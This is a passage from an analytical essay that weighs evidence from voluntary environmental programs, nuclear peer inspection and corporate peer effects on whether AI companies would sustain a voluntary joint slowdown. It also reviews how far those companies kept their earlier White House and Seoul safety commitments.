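These programs also supplemented binding law. The facilities in the ISO study were already subject to the Clean Air Act, and American manufacturers had to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined a voluntary program. Economists could test whether voluntary promises had worked because a compulsory system measured the results. Even so, a review in Resources (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvements. It concluded that voluntary programs are hard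 to defend where the aim is a major change in behavior, which a slowdown in AI would be.

### Companies that join late

In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) studied Climate Challenge, a program in which American electric utilities made voluntary commitments on greenhouse gases. Utilities that joined near the start were more likely to make substantive efforts, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. This pattern differs from conditional cooperation, in which a utility might wait until others had joined and then do its full share.

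This looks more like free riding on the program's reputation than matching others' efforts. But the researchers point out that early and late joiners were under different pressures, so the late joiners might have done little even if they had joined earlier. The finding is a reason not to judge an AI agreement by how many companies eventually sign it.

### Nuclear operators who inspected each other

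After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all reactors, so each operator had a direct interest in how the others ran theirs. King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

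Shared exposure makes inspections worth paying for, but each operator is still tempted to let the others pay. Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of 50 operators $1 billion, and inspecting one plant lowers the yearly chance of an accident there by one in 10,000. The inspection is then worth $100,000 a year to each operator and $5 million to all of them together. If it costs $1 million, no operator would pay for it alone, but all would gain by sharing the bill.

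An accident at one chemical firm could also hurt the others, as Bhopal had shown, yet Responsible Care failed to reduce its members' pollution. King and Lenox point to several differences between the two industries. There were fewer nuclear operators, and regulation limited competition between them. The institute also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

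AI developers resemble the nuclear operators in number and in their exposure to one another's accidents. But a utility that closed a reactor for repairs, unlike an AI developer that holds back, did not risk losing its market to a rival for good, and no regulator has comparable power to shut AI developers down. If the nuclear case is a guide, fear of a shared disaster can sustain mutual inspection, but probably only if some outside force can deal with a member that ignores the results.

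### What would count as conditional cooperation among firms

A company cooperates conditionally if it does more because its rivals do more, at a cost it doesn't expect to recover, and does less when they do less. Showing that companies improved at about the same time isn't enough to establish this. After Bhopal, chemical companies faced the same angry public and the same threat of regulation, so they could all have improved together without responding to one another.

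The strongest evidence that companies respond to rivals comes from shareholder votes. In *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility*, Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019) studied proposals on matters such as greenhouse gas emissions that narrowly passed or narrowly failed. A company where 50.1 percent of votes favor a proposal should be much like one where 49.9 percent do, so which companies have a competitor that adopts a proposal is close to random. An earlier version of the paper covers more than 3,000 companies that were not themselves voting. In the year after the vote, competitors' ratings for social responsibility were 30 percent of a standard deviation higher when a proposal had narrowly passed than when it had narrowly failed.

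Regulators and common shocks can't easily explain that difference, but commercial motives can. Around the vote, share prices fell for competitors that would find it harder to catch up. In a public goods game, one player's contribution makes the others richer, whereas here investors apparently thought one firm's contribution made some of its competitors poorer. Cao and colleagues conclude that companies copied each other in response to a competitive threat. In the earlier version of the paper, they leaned towards uninformed herding among competitors, which isn't reciprocity either.

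The remaining evidence is weaker. US Green Chamber's *Sustainability as a Competitive Edge* summarizes a study of the two largest firms in 48 manufacturing industries, which found that companies were likely to adopt new environmental practices if their rivals had improved the year before. Bi, Deltas and Khanna's *Adoption of Pollution Prevention* (2011) found that plants learned about cleaner technology from others in their industry. Copying a money-saving method is not returning a favor, and such methods also spread between plants with the same owner, which confirms that copying doesn't require reciprocity.

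None of these studies tests whether a company withdraws a costly effort when a rival does. This side of conditional cooperation would determine whether a joint slowdown collapses, and there is almost no field evidence about it from firms.

### How far AI companies kept earlier promises

AI companies had made joint promises before the White House accord of 2026. Seven companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models and to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in 2025 on their public disclosures. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The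 average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero in that category.

The scores depend on disclosure, so they may understate what companies did, especially on security, where companies have good reasons to keep details private. But a rival deciding whether to match a promise sees only what the company discloses. The first seven signatories scored higher on average than the companies that followed, which fits the pattern among the electric utilities. But those seven also included most of the largest developers, which had more staff to do the work and faced more scrutiny.

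The promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 came closer to a pause commitment. Sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The research organization METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, after the February deadline had passed.

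In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. As with Responsible Care, a company could adopt the required document without defining the commitments that would be expensive to keep.

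This record measures how well companies kept their promises, but not whether they responded to each other. Most of the leading developers signed at the same time and at a government's invitation, so almost no comparable companies remain outside the agreements. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted the same difficulty with self-regulation in other concentrated industries, where nearly every company joins at once. The White House commitments also did not ask anyone to slow down, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that a company would accept a delay in the race.
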